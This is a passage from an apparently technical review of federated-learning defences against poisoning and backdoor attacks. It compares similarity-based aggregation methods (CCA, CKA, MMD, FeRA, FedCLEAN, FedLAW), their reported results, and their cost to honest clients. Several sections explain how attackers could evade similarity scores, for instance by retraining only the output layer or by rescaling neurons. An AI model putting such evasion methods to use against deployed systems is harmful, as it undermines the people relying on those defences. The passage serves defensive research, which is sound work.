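With IID data, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance came within 2.3 points of kernel CKA under every attack. Most of the protection there must come from the clustering and weighting, since such different measures performed about equally well. The choice of measure mattered much more with non-IID data. Under the attack on Multi-Krum, the model's accuracy was at chance level (10%) with cosine similarity and 43.2% with kernel CKA.

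Linear CKA failed completely against Fang-Med, even with IID data. This is surprising, because Kornblith and colleagues found that linear and kernel CKA gave similar results on activations. The failure may be specific to weight matrices. Kernel CKA had the best accuracy in all six columns and linear CKA had the worst in four, so the results don't support a general conclusion that CKA works.

There is little reason to trust the smaller differences. The paper gives no error bars, and it reports two results for the combination of kernel CKA, Fang-Med and non-IID CIFAR-10: 41.0% here and 47.9% in the main results. That gap of nearly 7 points is far larger than the difference between kernel CKA and MMD in the same column.

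### Comparing clouds of activations

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two sets of points. When a network processes $n$ probe inputs, each input produces one activation vector, and the $n$ vectors form a cloud. MMD is small if the two networks' clouds occupy the same region:

$$\text{MMD}^2(X, Y) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i, y_j) - \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j)$$

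Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two networks' activation vectors for input $i$, and the kernel $k$ is large when two vectors are close together. The formula compares every vector of one network with every vector of the other, without using the fact that $x_i$ and $y_i$ come from the same input.

MMD and CCA can therefore give very different results for the same client. In the earlier two-neuron example, a client could swap the reference's responses to inputs 1 and 2. The two clouds would contain the same four points, so the MMD would be 0, the best possible score. The client's canonical correlations with the reference would be 1 and 0, so its mean CCA would be 0.5, the lowest possible in that example. Client A, which stretched and mixed the reference's neurons, has a mean CCA of 1 but an MMD above zero because the clouds differ. A good result for an MMD defence is thus very weak evidence of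 how CCA would have performed.

(Jeong and colleagues gloss the MMD in their comparison as CKA without its normalisation. That is a different quantity from the distance above, so the MMD row in their table may not describe it.)

*FLARE* (2022), by Wang, Xiao and colleagues, introduced this approach to the penultimate layer. As Jeong and colleagues describe it, the server computes the MMD between the penultimate-layer representations of every pair of clients and gives a low trust score to a client whose representations are far from the others'. The server scales the updates, averages them using the trust scores as weights, and keeps correcting the global model with its own data. Wang and colleagues had observed, across several datasets and network types, that honest clients' representations are closer to one another than to those of malicious clients.

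The abstract of *FLARE* claims resilience against state-of-the-art model poisoning. When Jeong and colleagues re-ran FLARE on CIFAR-10 with IID data and one malicious client in ten training on a single mislabelled image, it reached only 11.1%, while undefended averaging reached 64.7%. FLARE had stopped the model from learning, which Jeong and colleagues blame on its scaling each client's entire model by the same factor. A fault in the re-implementation or unsuitable settings could have had the same effect, and a run without attackers would have helped to distinguish these explanations. FLARE did better on Fashion-MNIST, reaching 71% to 79% in the IID runs.

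*Two Heads Are Better than One* (2025) uses MMD in a defence called GeminiGuard, with two changes. The server first removes suspicious updates by analysing their weights. It then feeds auxiliary data to the remaining models and concatenates the activations of every layer except the output layer. It measures the MMD between each pair of clients, averages each client's distances to the others, and converts the average into a trust score, using a temperature to set how sharply the score responds. The trust scores determine the aggregation weights.

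*Runtime Backdoor Detection* (2025) also measures the dissimilarity between clients' networks, but excludes outliers one step at a time instead of weighting them. *Exploring Representational Similarity Analysis to Protect Federated Learning from Data Poisoning* (2024) applies the idea to label flipping.

### Backdoored clients that change too little

All of these methods distrust clients that are unusually far from a reference, but Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025), in *Defending the Edge*, found a reason to distrust some that are unusually close. They compared each client's penultimate-layer activations with the global model's and measured how much the difference varied across inputs. Honest clients, who train on varied data, changed their activations in many directions, while clients that planted a backdoor changed them less. Along the five strongest directions, the variance of the change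 was on average 68% lower for malicious clients than for honest ones.

One proposed explanation is that a backdoor has to keep working for many rounds while honest updates change the model, so the attacker's training ties the trigger to a small, stable region of activation space, which suppresses variation elsewhere.

If this holds generally, a server that weights clients by their similarity to the global model would give the most weight to poisoned clients, because a client whose activations have hardly changed gets a CCA or CKA score close to 1. FedCC's results don't contradict this, since its clearest successes were against untargeted attacks, which push the model away from its previous state. Poisoned clients may look too different under some attacks and too similar under others.

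The defence, FeRA, looks for both. The server keeps 64 images taken from the test set and runs every client's model and the global model on them. With $H_k$ as client $k$'s activations and $H$ as the global model's, it computes $D_k = H_k - H$. (Subtraction makes sense here because all clients start from the global model, so their neurons are in the same order.) It then proceeds as follows:

1. It computes the largest variance of $D_k$ along any direction and the overall size of $D_k$. It standardises both across clients and adds them with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.
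2. It computes the cosine similarity between the client's parameters and the global model's, and the client's highest cosine similarity to any other client.
3. It flags a client as too consistent if it is in the lower half for the combined score, in the lower half for similarity to the global model, and in the top 40% for similarity to another client.
4. It separately flags a client as oversized if its largest variance is far above the median client's.
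5. It multiplies the updates of flagged clients by 0.1 and otherwise averages as in FedAvg.

Because the consistency test uses ranks, it can flag honest clients even when there is no attack. If the three rankings were unrelated among honest clients, the test would flag 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10%, of them every round. Flagged clients keep some influence because their weights are multiplied by 0.1 instead of being set to zero. Like any fixed weight, this factor gives no firm protection against a very large update.

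Obioma and colleagues tested FeRA with 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and sampled ten clients per round. They used ResNet-18, which on CIFAR-10 had trained for 2,000 clean rounds before the attack began. The table shows results under Neurotoxin, an attack in which the backdoor is placed in parameters that change slowly, so that later honest updates don't overwrite it. Each cell gives the test accuracy and then the backdoor's success rate.

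| Defence | Alpha 0.2 | Alpha 0.5 | Alpha 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.3% / 93.7% | 87.9% / 91.5% | 87.5% / 89.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 76.1% / 89.3% | 77.5% / 87.6% | 78.4% / 85.5% |
| FLTrust | 85.9% / 10.4% | 86.5% / 8.7% | 86.9% / 7.2% |
| FeRA | 84.1% / 1.7% | 87.2% / 1.4% | 86.9% / 1.9% |

The average of FeRA's three success rates is the 1.67% that the abstract gives for "different non-IID settings", so the headline figure covers one attack on one dataset. A broader test used eight backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. The average success rate was 1.9% at alpha 0.2 and 7.6% at alpha 0.1, where three of the attacks succeeded between 13% and 19% of the time. (That test labels alpha 1.0 as IID, although clients' data at that value is still clearly uneven.)

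In an ablation, Obioma and colleagues repeated the Neurotoxin test at alpha 0.5 using different layers. The backdoor succeeded 1.4% of the time with the penultimate layer, 10.6% with a middle layer, and 92.8% when they joined an early, a middle and the penultimate layer. Joining layers made the defence fail, presumably because variation among honest clients in the extra activations obscured the signal. GeminiGuard also joins layers, but it uses them to compute MMD, so it may not have the same problem. In Yin and colleagues' encrypted system, checking several layers by cosine similarity helped.

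The other ablation used the Anticipate attack, which plans for the updates that other clients will make in later rounds. The backdoor succeeded 95.5% of the time when the server tested only for excessive consistency, and 1.8% of the time when it also flagged oversized changes. Neither ablation separates the activation scores from the parameter similarities in the consistency test, so it is unclear how much of FeRA's success comes from representations.

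As with FedCC, differences of a few points may not be meaningful. The undefended accuracy under Neurotoxin at alpha 0.5 is 87.9% in the table above but 90.2% in the ablation. Variation of this size could explain FeRA's effect on accuracy, but not the drop in backdoor success from around 90% to below 2%. Obioma and colleagues also report that FeRA works less well on shallow networks, where backdoors on MNIST-type datasets succeeded 4% to 15% of the time. FedCC's tests used mostly shallow networks.

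### Learning what honest activations look like

*FedCLEAN* (Ben Ghali, Bellafqira and Coatrieux, 2025) replaces the pairwise measure with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder reconstructs data similar to its training data well and unfamiliar data badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the input is unusual.

Before federated training starts, the server trains a copy of the initial global model on a small labelled dataset. It records the activations at several points during this training and trains the autoencoder to reproduce them. In each round, it passes every client's activations on the same dataset through the autoencoder. It then builds a cluster of trusted clients step by step from the reconstruction errors and rejects the rest. (The paper calls the server's dataset a "trigger set", but it has no connection with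 backdoor triggers.)

FedCLEAN was developed from an earlier defence, FedCAM, which rejected every client whose error was above the mean. This fixed rule removed about half of the participants in each round, whether or not they were attackers. With non-IID data, the clients with the most distinctive data had errors similar to the attackers'. For FedCLEAN, Ben Ghali and colleagues changed how the autoencoder trains so that it also reconstructs honest outliers. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they report that FedCLEAN resists untargeted attacks and rejects almost no honest clients, even when there is no attack.

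They chose exclusion because they think one malicious update that gets through is enough to ruin the global model, so the defence must catch every attacker in every round. If the server limited the length of updates, it could tolerate an occasional miss and reduce the weight of doubtful clients instead of excluding them.

They also left out backdoors, arguing that planting one is very hard when clients' data is non-IID. In Obioma and colleagues' undefended runs, however, Neurotoxin succeeded 93.7% of the time at alpha 0.2, slightly more often than with milder skew.

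*Fed-LSAE* uses a similar design for federated systems that detect cyberattacks. It passes the penultimate layer through an autoencoder and excludes clients that look malicious.

AdaAggRL, like RECESS, compares each client with its own past. The server uses a client's parameters to simulate the distribution of the client's training data, then compares that distribution with the one from earlier rounds. An honest client samples from the same local data each round, so its simulated distribution should stay stable, while an attacker's should change irregularly. The server uses reinforcement learning instead of a fixed formula to learn how to turn the similarities into aggregation weights. A client with rare classes could do well under this scheme because its data, though unusual, stays the same.

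### Whose results these are

| Defence | What the server measures | Reference | From score to weight | Test setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedCC | Kernel CKA of second-to-last layer's weights | Global model | Two clusters, then weights based on CKA | 10 or 100 clients, three image datasets, IID and alpha 0.2 |
| FLARE | MMD of penultimate-layer activations | Other clients | Trust scores as weights | Re-run in FedCC's setting |
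| FeRA | Variance and size of changes in activations, cosine of parameters | Global model and other clients | Flagged updates multiplied by 0.1 | 10 or 100 clients, mostly ResNet-18, alpha 0.1 to 1.0 |
| FedCLEAN | Autoencoder's error on activations | Server's own training run | Exclusion | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, untargeted attacks |

The figures for FedCC, FeRA and FedCLEAN come from the teams that designed them, while those for FLARE come from a rival team whose re-run contradicts the original claim. Researchers have little incentive to tune the defences they compare with their own, so a poor result for one of those defences is weak evidence against it.

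Results for FLTrust differ widely between two studies. In Jeong and colleagues' tests, it left CIFAR-10 accuracy at chance level under Fang-Med, even with IID data. In Obioma and colleagues' tests, it kept accuracy near 86% and was the strongest baseline against Neurotoxin at every level of skew. The studies used different attacks, and FLTrust itself also differed, since only Obioma and colleagues describe it with its trusted dataset.

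Researchers have also rarely compared the representation-based defences with one another. Obioma and colleagues criticise FedAvgCKA, by Walter, Nepal and Kanhere (2024), for relying on a single measure, but the baselines for FeRA do not include FedAvgCKA, FedCC or FLARE.

### What a fair test of CCA against CKA would need

Replacing CKA with CCA in FedCC and leaving everything else unchanged would not be a fair test of CCA, because FedCC compares weight matrices. In its CIFAR-10 network, the second-to-last layer has 128 neurons with 256 incoming weights each. If each neuron is a row, CCA treats the matrix as 128 samples of 256 variables, so any two full-rank matrices get a perfect score. If the matrix is transposed to have 256 rows and 128 columns, two unrelated matrices still have an expected mean squared CCA of about 0.50.

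FeRA's 64 images would also be too few, because the penultimate layer has up to 512 neurons and every client's mean CCA could be 1. At twenty images per neuron, a layer of 128 neurons needs about 2,560 images. If the server instead reduces each representation to a few directions, it has to do the same for CKA, or the results could differ because of the reduction as well as the measure.

The scores also need to be on a common scale before the server converts them to weights. Suppose nine honest clients each score 0.9 and the attacker scores 0.6. Proportional weighting gives the attacker 6.9% of the total weight. Squaring the scores to 0.81 and 0.36 reduces the attacker's share to 4.7%, which looks like a better defence even though the squares rank the clients identically and add no information. Mean CCA and mean squared CCA differ in a similar way, and CKA has its own scale.

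One remedy is to compare the measures before any weighting. The experimenter records every client's model during a single training run and scores each model by all the measures. For each measure, the experimenter then sets the cut-off to reject the same share of honest clients, say 5%, and counts how many attackers it also rejects. Separate runs would test the measures on different models, because the weights in the first round change the global model that clients receive in the second.

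Full runs would still be needed to measure the effect on the global model. They should use the same length limit with every similarity measure, include runs without an attack, and record the weight given to honest clients with rare classes. A control with random scores would show how much of the protection comes from the rest of the system. In FedCC's IID tests, the rest of the system seems to have provided most of it.

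Such a test also needs many more repetitions than is usual in these papers. If FedCC's two results, 41.0% and 47.9%, differ only because of ordinary variation between runs, the standard deviation is about 5 points. Detecting a 10-point difference between CCA and CKA with 80% power at the 5% significance level would then take about 4 runs with each measure, and a 3-point difference would take about 40.

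## Accuracy when honest clients hold different data

Even in a round without attackers, a weighting rule reduces the influence of the honest client with the lowest similarity score. The resulting loss of accuracy depends on how much honest clients' representations differ and on what that client's data contains that the others' data lacks.

### Why the deep layers drift apart

Suppose one client has only pictures of cats and another has only pictures of dogs. Both start the round from the same global model. For each image, the output layer multiplies the penultimate-layer activations $h$ by a weight vector $o_c$ for every class $c$, then converts the results into probabilities $p_c$. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, a training step pushes the class weights and the activations in these directions:

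$$\Delta o_c \propto (y_c - p_c)\,h \qquad\qquad \Delta h \propto \sum_c (y_c - p_c)\,o_c$$

Here $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. On the cat client, $y_{\text{dog}}$ is always 0, so every step pushes the dog weights and the activations away from each other. The dog client does the same to the cat weights, so the late layers of the two models move in roughly opposite directions. *GC-Fed* (Seo, Catak and colleagues, 2025) likewise attributes the large differences between clients' output layers to missing and unevenly distributed classes.

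The early layers have less reason to differ, because the edges and textures they detect are useful for both animals.

CCA ignores some of this drift, since stretching a layer unevenly can lower its CKA but not its canonical correlations. Most measurements in federated systems use CKA, so they may overstate how much honest clients would lose under CCA.

### Similarity layer by layer

Elhussein, Pollet and Gürsov (2025), in *PLayer-FL*, measured how far client models had drifted apart at the point where a server would first score them. All clients started from the same model and made one pass over their own data, with no averaging. Measured by CKA, their early layers were still very similar, but their later layers had diverged sharply. Further training increased this difference. The datasets included skin photographs divided by hospital and tweets divided by user, so artificial label skew alone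 does not explain the pattern.

Seo and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with five of 200 clients taking part in each round. Clients with non-IID data had lower centered kernel alignment (CKA) with the global model than clients with IID data.

In *Internal Cross-layer Gradients for Extending Homogeneity to Heterogeneity in Federated Learning*, Chan, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained ResNets and vision Transformers on CIFAR-10, with IID or non-IID data and with client models of equal or different sizes. CKA similarity between clients was lower in the deeper layers. Settings with higher accuracy also had higher CKA in those layers, and accuracy and CKA rose together during training. Some of the differences between settings come from the mix of model sizes rather than the data.

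Shah, Dube and colleagues (2021) made the measurements closest to a CCA defence, using SVCCA, in *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning*. Their clients trained on images altered to fool the model, which protects against doctored inputs at test time, not against poisoning. With five clients, each held 92% of the CIFAR-10 examples of two classes and 2% of the examples of each of the other eight. They compared two of the clients' models, which had nine convolutional layers, and found that layers 5 to 8 drifted more than the first four.

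The SVCCA scores were also lower when clients made 50 passes over their data per round than when they made 20, and generally lower for adversarial training than for ordinary training. A server could therefore give an honest client less weight just because it trained for longer or tried to make its model more robust. However, comparing two clients provides little information about the benign spread, the range of honest clients' scores that a server would use to set its floor.

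### Higher similarity does not always mean a better model

Skewed data lowers both client similarity and accuracy, so the two would be correlated even if similarity had no effect on accuracy. These results therefore don't show that a server can raise accuracy by giving more weight to similar clients. Changing the weights leaves the clients' data as skewed as before.

The three studies that raised similarity did so by changing how the models trained:

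- Chan and colleagues added gradients from early layers to those of deeper layers in the server's model. On CIFAR-10 with ResNets of different sizes and alpha 0.5, accuracy rose from 64.8% to 67.8%.
- Seo and colleagues subtracted the mean from the gradients of each output channel. They did this during local training for most layers and on the server for the classifier. With five of 200 clients per round and alpha 0.05, accuracy rose from 45.1% to 64.2%.
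- Shah and colleagues penalised clients for moving away from the other clients' previous models. With five clients and 50 local passes, accuracy rose from 63.8% to 65.2% on ordinary images and from 24.5% to 32.0% on altered ones.

Similarity rose in all three cases, but none of them tested whether weighting clients by similarity would have had the same effect.

In one exception among Chan and colleagues' results, their method made the smallest client models less similar to the others in one group of deep layers, although those models were about as accurate as before. The gap widened because the larger models had improved, so a server weighting clients by similarity would have reduced the small models' influence.

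Yan, Cui and colleagues (2024), who are not the group behind RECESS, tested the link more directly in *Balancing Similarity and Complementarity for Federated Learning*. They combined the models of two clients while making the clients' data gradually more different. The combined accuracy was highest when the data differed moderately. It was lower when the models were most alike and when the data differed too much. This makes sense because a client gains no new information from another client with identical data.

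### What a sixfold cut does to a rare class

In the earlier five-client example, the softmax at temperature 0.1 reduced the rare-class client's weight from 20% to 3.3%. The effect on a single class is easiest to calculate when each client takes one training step. Let $q_{k,c}$ be the share of client $k$'s examples that belong to class $c$, and let $d_c$ be the average step that examples of this class produce. If examples of a class look alike across clients, then client $k$'s update is $\sum_c q_{k,c}\, d_c$, and the server's weighted average is

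$$\sum_k a_k \sum_c q_{k,c}\, d_c = \sum_c \Big(\sum_k a_k\, q_{k,c}\Big)\, d_c$$

The bracket on the right is the class's effective share of the training data. If only client $r$ has the class, this share is $a_r\, q_{r,c}$, so it is proportional to the client's weight. If the class makes up half of the client's data, its effective share is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, with equal weights. With the softmax, the share is 0.033 × 0.5, or about 1.6%, which is almost like removing five of every six examples of the class from training.

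With many local steps, the update is no longer an exact sum over classes, but the weight still multiplies everything the client sends.

The less often a class appears in training, the less often a classifier predicts it. A well-calibrated model might assign an image equal probabilities of belonging to a rare class and a common one. If the rare class's share of the training data falls sixfold and the common class's share stays the same, Bayes' rule changes the odds from 1:1 to 1:6. The probability of the rare class drops from 50% to 14%, so the model picks the common class. Clear images are affected less, and a large enough model may still learn the class after many more rounds.

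Length limits and random sampling can further reduce a rare-class client's influence. Suppose the client already has a sixth of its normal weight. If its update is twice as long as the server's length limit, the server halves it, which leaves the client with a twelfth of its normal influence. With five of 200 clients sampled per round, as in Seo and colleagues' tests, a client takes part in about 20 of 800 rounds. At a sixth of its normal weight, its total contribution over those 20 rounds is little more than it would make in three rounds at normal weight.

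The loss of accuracy may also reinforce itself. If the global model doesn't learn the rare class, the client starts the next round with a large error on its own images. It then has to change the model more than the other clients do, which probably lowers its similarity score again.

Overall accuracy can hide these effects. In the invented figures below, similarity weighting raises accuracy on the common classes by one point but lowers it on the rare class by 50 points.

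| Accuracy on | Equal weights | Similarity weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common classes | 80% | 81% |
| Rare class | 70% | 20% |
| Whole test set, 10% from the rare class | 79.0% | 74.9% |
| Whole test set, 1% from the rare class | 79.9% | 80.4% |

If the rare class is as rare in the test set as in practice, the model appears to have improved. FedCC's non-IID results are overall accuracies, so they can't rule out a loss of this kind. Accuracy for each class would reveal it, as would macro-F1, which Elhussein and colleagues use as their main measure. Macro-F1 combines false alarms and misses into one score for each class, then averages the scores, so a class with ten test images counts as much as one with a thousand.

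### When it helps to down-weight honest clients

Honest clients can also send updates that harm the model. Seo and colleagues tested a version of their method that changed only the server's step. At alpha 0.05, with five of 100 clients per round, accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance level. This happened immediately after the server encountered several clients that each had a single class, and Seo and colleagues attribute it to exploding gradients during local training. Reducing those clients' weight might have prevented the failure. But Seo and colleagues suggest that clipping the gradients could also have prevented it, and clipping doesn't require a similarity score.

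Similarity weighting without attackers has had some success in medical imaging. Khan, Jafaritadi and colleagues proposed SimAgg in 2021 for the Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge, in which models learn to outline brain tumours in scans from many hospitals. SimAgg measures how far each client's parameters $w_k$ are from the unweighted mean $\bar w$, and averages the resulting weight with FedAvg's:

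$$a_k = \frac{1}{2}\left(u_k + \frac{n_k}{n}\right) \qquad\qquad u_k = \frac{1/(\lvert w_k - \bar w\rvert + \epsilon)}{\sum_j 1/(\lvert w_j - \bar w\rvert + \epsilon)}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose five hospitals have the same number of scans, and one is three times as far from the mean as each of the others. Its $u_k$ is 7.7%, so its final weight is 13.8%, compared with 21.5% for each of the others.

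Half of each client's SimAgg weight depends only on dataset size, so every client keeps at least half of its FedAvg weight. A rare class would therefore lose at most half of its share, instead of five sixths. But malicious clients also keep at least half of their weight, and SimAgg does not limit the length of their updates.

A regularised version, RegSimAgg, came third in the 2022 challenge's weight-aggregation task. In the 2024 round, the best of six teams used a different method based on PID controllers, which keep machines at a set point. These rankings compare complete systems, so they don't isolate the effect of similarity weights. SimProx, which blends cosine and Gaussian similarity, also uses similarity weights to handle uneven data.

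Tumour segmentation is a favourable case for this approach because hospitals differ in their scanners and patients but all label the same few tumour regions. This is mostly feature skew, so reducing one hospital's weight rarely removes a whole class from training. Under label skew, reducing a client's weight can remove a class, because few other clients may have examples of it.

### Learning the weights

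The server can also learn the weights during training instead of calculating them from a similarity score. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, propose a method called FedLAW that chooses the model and the weights together, so as to minimise the clients' weighted average loss. Each round has five steps:

1. The server sends out the global model, and each client $i$ returns its gradient $g_i$.
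2. The server takes a trial step using the current weights and sends the trial model to the clients. Each client returns its loss $f_i$ and its gradient $\tilde g_i$ on the trial model.
3. The server computes a provisional weight for each client, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes:

$$h_i = a_i + \alpha\beta \Big\langle g_i, \sum_j a_j \tilde g_j \Big\rangle - \beta f_i$$

4. It keeps the $s$ clients with the highest values, sets the other weights to zero, and finds the closest valid weights. These must sum to 1, and none may exceed a cap.
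5. It goes back to the original model and takes the real step with the new weights.

A client gains weight if its gradient agrees with the weighted average gradient on the trial model, and loses weight if its loss is high.

Parsa and colleagues tested FedLAW with 200 clients, up to 40% of them malicious. On CIFAR-10 with moderate skew and 40% of clients flipping labels, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for the best other defence. With stronger skew and 40% of clients reversing their gradients, it reached 59.4%, compared with 56.2%. Against the A Little Is Enough attack, it did about as well as the strongest other defence.

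They argue that existing defences give equal weights to all the clients they keep, which can leave some classes under-represented. But FLTrust, which they did not include in their comparison, uses unequal weights. It is also unclear whether FedLAW corrects the imbalance. A client whose rare class the global model hasn't learned will have a high loss, and the last term of the formula then lowers its weight. The cap forces the server to spread the weight over several clients, but not to include that one.

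The tests don't settle how differences in honest clients' data affect accuracy. They use ten groups of clients, one per class, and each group receives most of the examples of its class. Each group has about 20 clients, so no class depends on a single client. The weights settle within about 20 rounds, so a client that loses its weight early may not get it back.

### Rewarding useful differences

Yan and colleagues' remedy, FedSaC, rewards certain differences between clients. They separate a client's data distribution into $p(x)$, which describes its inputs, and $p(y \mid x)$, which describes how inputs relate to labels. Clients with different inputs can learn from each other if they label the same input the same way.

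FedSaC builds a separate model for each client. After training, each client sends the server its parameters and a subspace, computed by singular value decomposition, that summarises its features. The server then chooses how much each client should learn from every other client, favouring those with similar parameters and complementary features. Yan and colleagues report that FedSaC beat 12 other methods on single-modality data and four on multimodal data.

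The distinction between unusual inputs and unusual labelling also helps with defence. Ideally, a security score would respond to a client that flips the labels on ordinary inputs, but not to an honest client whose inputs are unusual because it holds rare classes. CCA on a late layer may respond to both, and a server that treats a low score as a sign of useful variety could give more weight to an attacker. FedSaC was designed for cooperation between honest clients.

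### Comparing like with like

Another option is to cluster clients with similar data, then score each client only against its own cluster. The client that scored 0.70 in the five-client example might score 0.95 against others with the same rare classes. The clustering systems based on principal angles already do this clustering.

Clustering doesn't help a client that is the only one with its class, because its cluster contains no other client to compare it with. It also makes small clusters easier for attackers to dominate. Four malicious clients out of 20 are a minority, but if they all join a cluster with three honest clients, they outnumber them, and the honest clients become the outliers.

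### Sharing only the early layers

PLayer-FL avoids averaging the layers that differ most between honest clients. After the first pass over the data, each client uses each layer's parameters and gradients to calculate how sensitive its loss is to changes in that layer. The server finds the point where this sensitivity jumps. From then on, it averages only the layers before that point, and each client keeps its own later layers.

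The table shows macro-F1 scores, averaged over clients.

| Dataset | Training alone | FedAvg | PLayer-FL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST | 75.9 | 75.6 | 79.3 |
| EMNIST, handwritten characters | 56.9 | 64.2 | 62.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.6 | 65.4 | 67.1 |
| Skin lesions, by hospital | 53.1 | 43.3 | 52.1 |
| Heart disease | 42.0 | 40.4 | 41.9 |
| Tweets, by user | 57.4 | 52.6 | 59.6 |
| Hospital notes, by diagnosis | 58.6 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

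On the skin lesion dataset, FedAvg scored almost ten points lower than hospitals that trained alone, and PLayer-FL recovered nearly all of that loss. PLayer-FL also had the best average rank of the 12 methods tested. Elhussein and colleagues write that it was in the top three on every dataset, but six methods scored higher on EMNIST.

This arrangement is attractive for a similarity defence because the server would score and weight only the layers where honest clients agree, and a client with rare classes would keep the late layers that recognise them. But other clients would not learn those classes from that client, and early layers may not reveal false labels, as in Morcos and colleagues' experiment.

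### Narrowing the benign spread

If honest clients drift less, the server can set a higher floor without excluding more of them. Seo and colleagues' gradient method and Shah and colleagues' penalty both aim to reduce drift, as does a 2021 method by Son, Kim and Chung. That method is also called FedCKA but is unrelated to the two methods of that name above. It adds a CKA-based term to each client's training loss for selected layers and does not change the aggregation weights.

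These methods could reduce the harm a similarity defence does to honest clients with unusual data, but the server can't check that a client has followed them. A malicious client can add the same term to its loss and raise its similarity score while it trains on poisoned data.

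## Harmful changes that a similarity score can miss

Similarity weighting can take away most of an honest client's influence. It can also give a high score to a model that behaves badly.

Klabunde and colleagues distinguish representational similarity, which compares two networks' activations within a layer, as CCA and CKA do, from functional similarity, which compares their outputs, such as the classes they predict for the same image. If two networks behave differently, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the difference comes only from the output layer. But a high similarity score at one layer, on one set of inputs, does not guarantee that the networks behave alike.

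### A changed output layer

Let $X$ be the global model's penultimate-layer activations on the probe set and $W$ its output-layer weights, so that the class scores are $XW$. Suppose a client changes only the output layer, replacing $W$ with $W'$. Its penultimate-layer activations are still $X$, so every canonical correlation with the global model is 1, whatever $W'$ contains. For example, if $W'$ is $W$ with the columns for cats and dogs swapped, the client's model classifies as dogs all the images that the global model classifies as cats, and vice versa.

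An attacker can evade the similarity score by freezing the lower layers and training only the output layer on false labels. This attack also evades CKA and any other measure taken at the penultimate layer. A limit on update length restricts how far the output layer can move in one round.

A defence could compare more layers, including the output. Earlier layers add little here because the attacker has not changed them, and they are also poor evidence in general. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) compared a network trained properly on CIFAR-10 with one that had memorised random labels and one that had never been trained. In the early layers, the properly trained network had high CKA with both of the others, although the networks' filters looked nothing alike.

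Running CCA on the class scores doesn't solve the problem either. CCA is unaffected by the order of the columns, but in the output layer that order determines which class each column represents. Klabunde and colleagues note that any measure with this property treats two models as equivalent even if they assign 100% probability to different classes. A label-flipping attack that reverses the ten digits just reorders the columns, so a perfectly flipped model has a CCA and a CKA of 1 with the original at the output too.

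The server has to compare the outputs class by class. The simplest measure is disagreement, the share of the $n$ probe inputs for which two models predict different classes:

$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : \hat c_i \ne \hat c_i'\,\}$$

Here $\hat c_i$ and $\hat c_i'$ are the two models' predictions for input $i$. The flipped digit model's predictions differ from the original's on every input, and the server can detect this without labels.

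Honest clients can also disagree a lot. Two models that are each wrong 40% of the time can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 80% of inputs. A client that has only cat pictures may end up labeling nearly everything a cat, and on an even mix of ten classes it would then disagree with an accurate reference model about 90% of the time. Disagreement shows that a model's predictions have changed, but it can't distinguish a poisoned client from an honest one like this.

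### Rescaled, reordered and shifted neurons

Suppose the client keeps the output layer $W$ and changes the activations from $X$ to $XA$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix. The columns of $X$ and $XA$ span the same subspace, so their CCA similarity is 1. But the output layer does not compensate for $A$, so the class scores change from $XW$ to $XAW$.

In this example, a network has two penultimate neurons, one for cats and one for dogs, whose values serve directly as the class scores. For one image the values are (2, 1), so the network predicts a cat with 73% probability. The table applies four changes to the activations of every input and lists which measures each one would change. Procrustes distance compares two representations by rotating one to fit the other, here after the usual centring and scaling to a common overall size. Subtraction compares the raw activations neuron by neuron.

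| Change | New activations | Prediction | CCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes | Subtraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog neuron multiplied by 5 | (2, 5) | Dog | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The two neurons swapped | (1, 2) | Dog | No | No | No | Yes |
| 3 added to the dog neuron | (2, 4) | Dog | No | No | No | Yes |
| Both neurons multiplied by 10 | (20, 10) | Cat, 99.995% | No | No | No | Yes |

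A client can rescale or reorder neurons by editing their incoming weights. Adding an exact constant to a neuron's output is harder if the layer sets negative values to zero, as many do. PWCCA can't detect any of these changes because they leave every correlation at 1, so the weighted average is also 1. SVCCA can detect uneven stretching, but only if it changes which directions meet the variance cut-off.

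Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this gap on real networks in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*. They took two networks trained on the same images from different random starts and stitched them together, feeding the activations of the first network's early layers into the later layers of the second. Without any adjustment, the stitched ResNet-20 networks imitated the second network very badly, with an average cross-entropy of 4.69, where uniform guessing among ten classes gives 2.3. After they trained a linear layer to translate between the two halves, the stitched networks came close to full accuracy at most layers. CCA gives the same score with or without the translation, because an invertible linear layer does not change it.

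They also tracked several measures while training the translating layer in a smaller network. SVCCA fluctuated without following performance, and CKA tended to fall as performance rose.

Adding a measure that responds to scale catches some of the changes that CCA misses. Ding and colleagues analyzed two representations that vary along the same directions but by different amounts. Every CCA-based distance between them is zero, while the squared Procrustes distance is the sum of the squared differences between the amounts. CKA depends mostly on the largest amounts. Procrustes is therefore the better addition, but it still misses any rotation or reordering, as the table shows.

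In federated learning, the server has less need to ignore these changes because all clients in a round start from the same model. It can subtract one set of activations from the other, as FeRA does, which reveals all four changes in the table. However, subtraction measures distance, so an honest client with unusual data gets a large distance, much as it does with Krum or the median. No one seems to have tested whether honest clients rescale their layers enough in a normal round to cause false alarms.

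### Inputs outside the probe set

A backdoor acts on inputs that carry a trigger, and a clean probe set contains none. Let $h(x)$ be the reference network's penultimate activations for input $x$, and suppose the client's are

$$h_k(x) = h(x) + s(x)\,v$$

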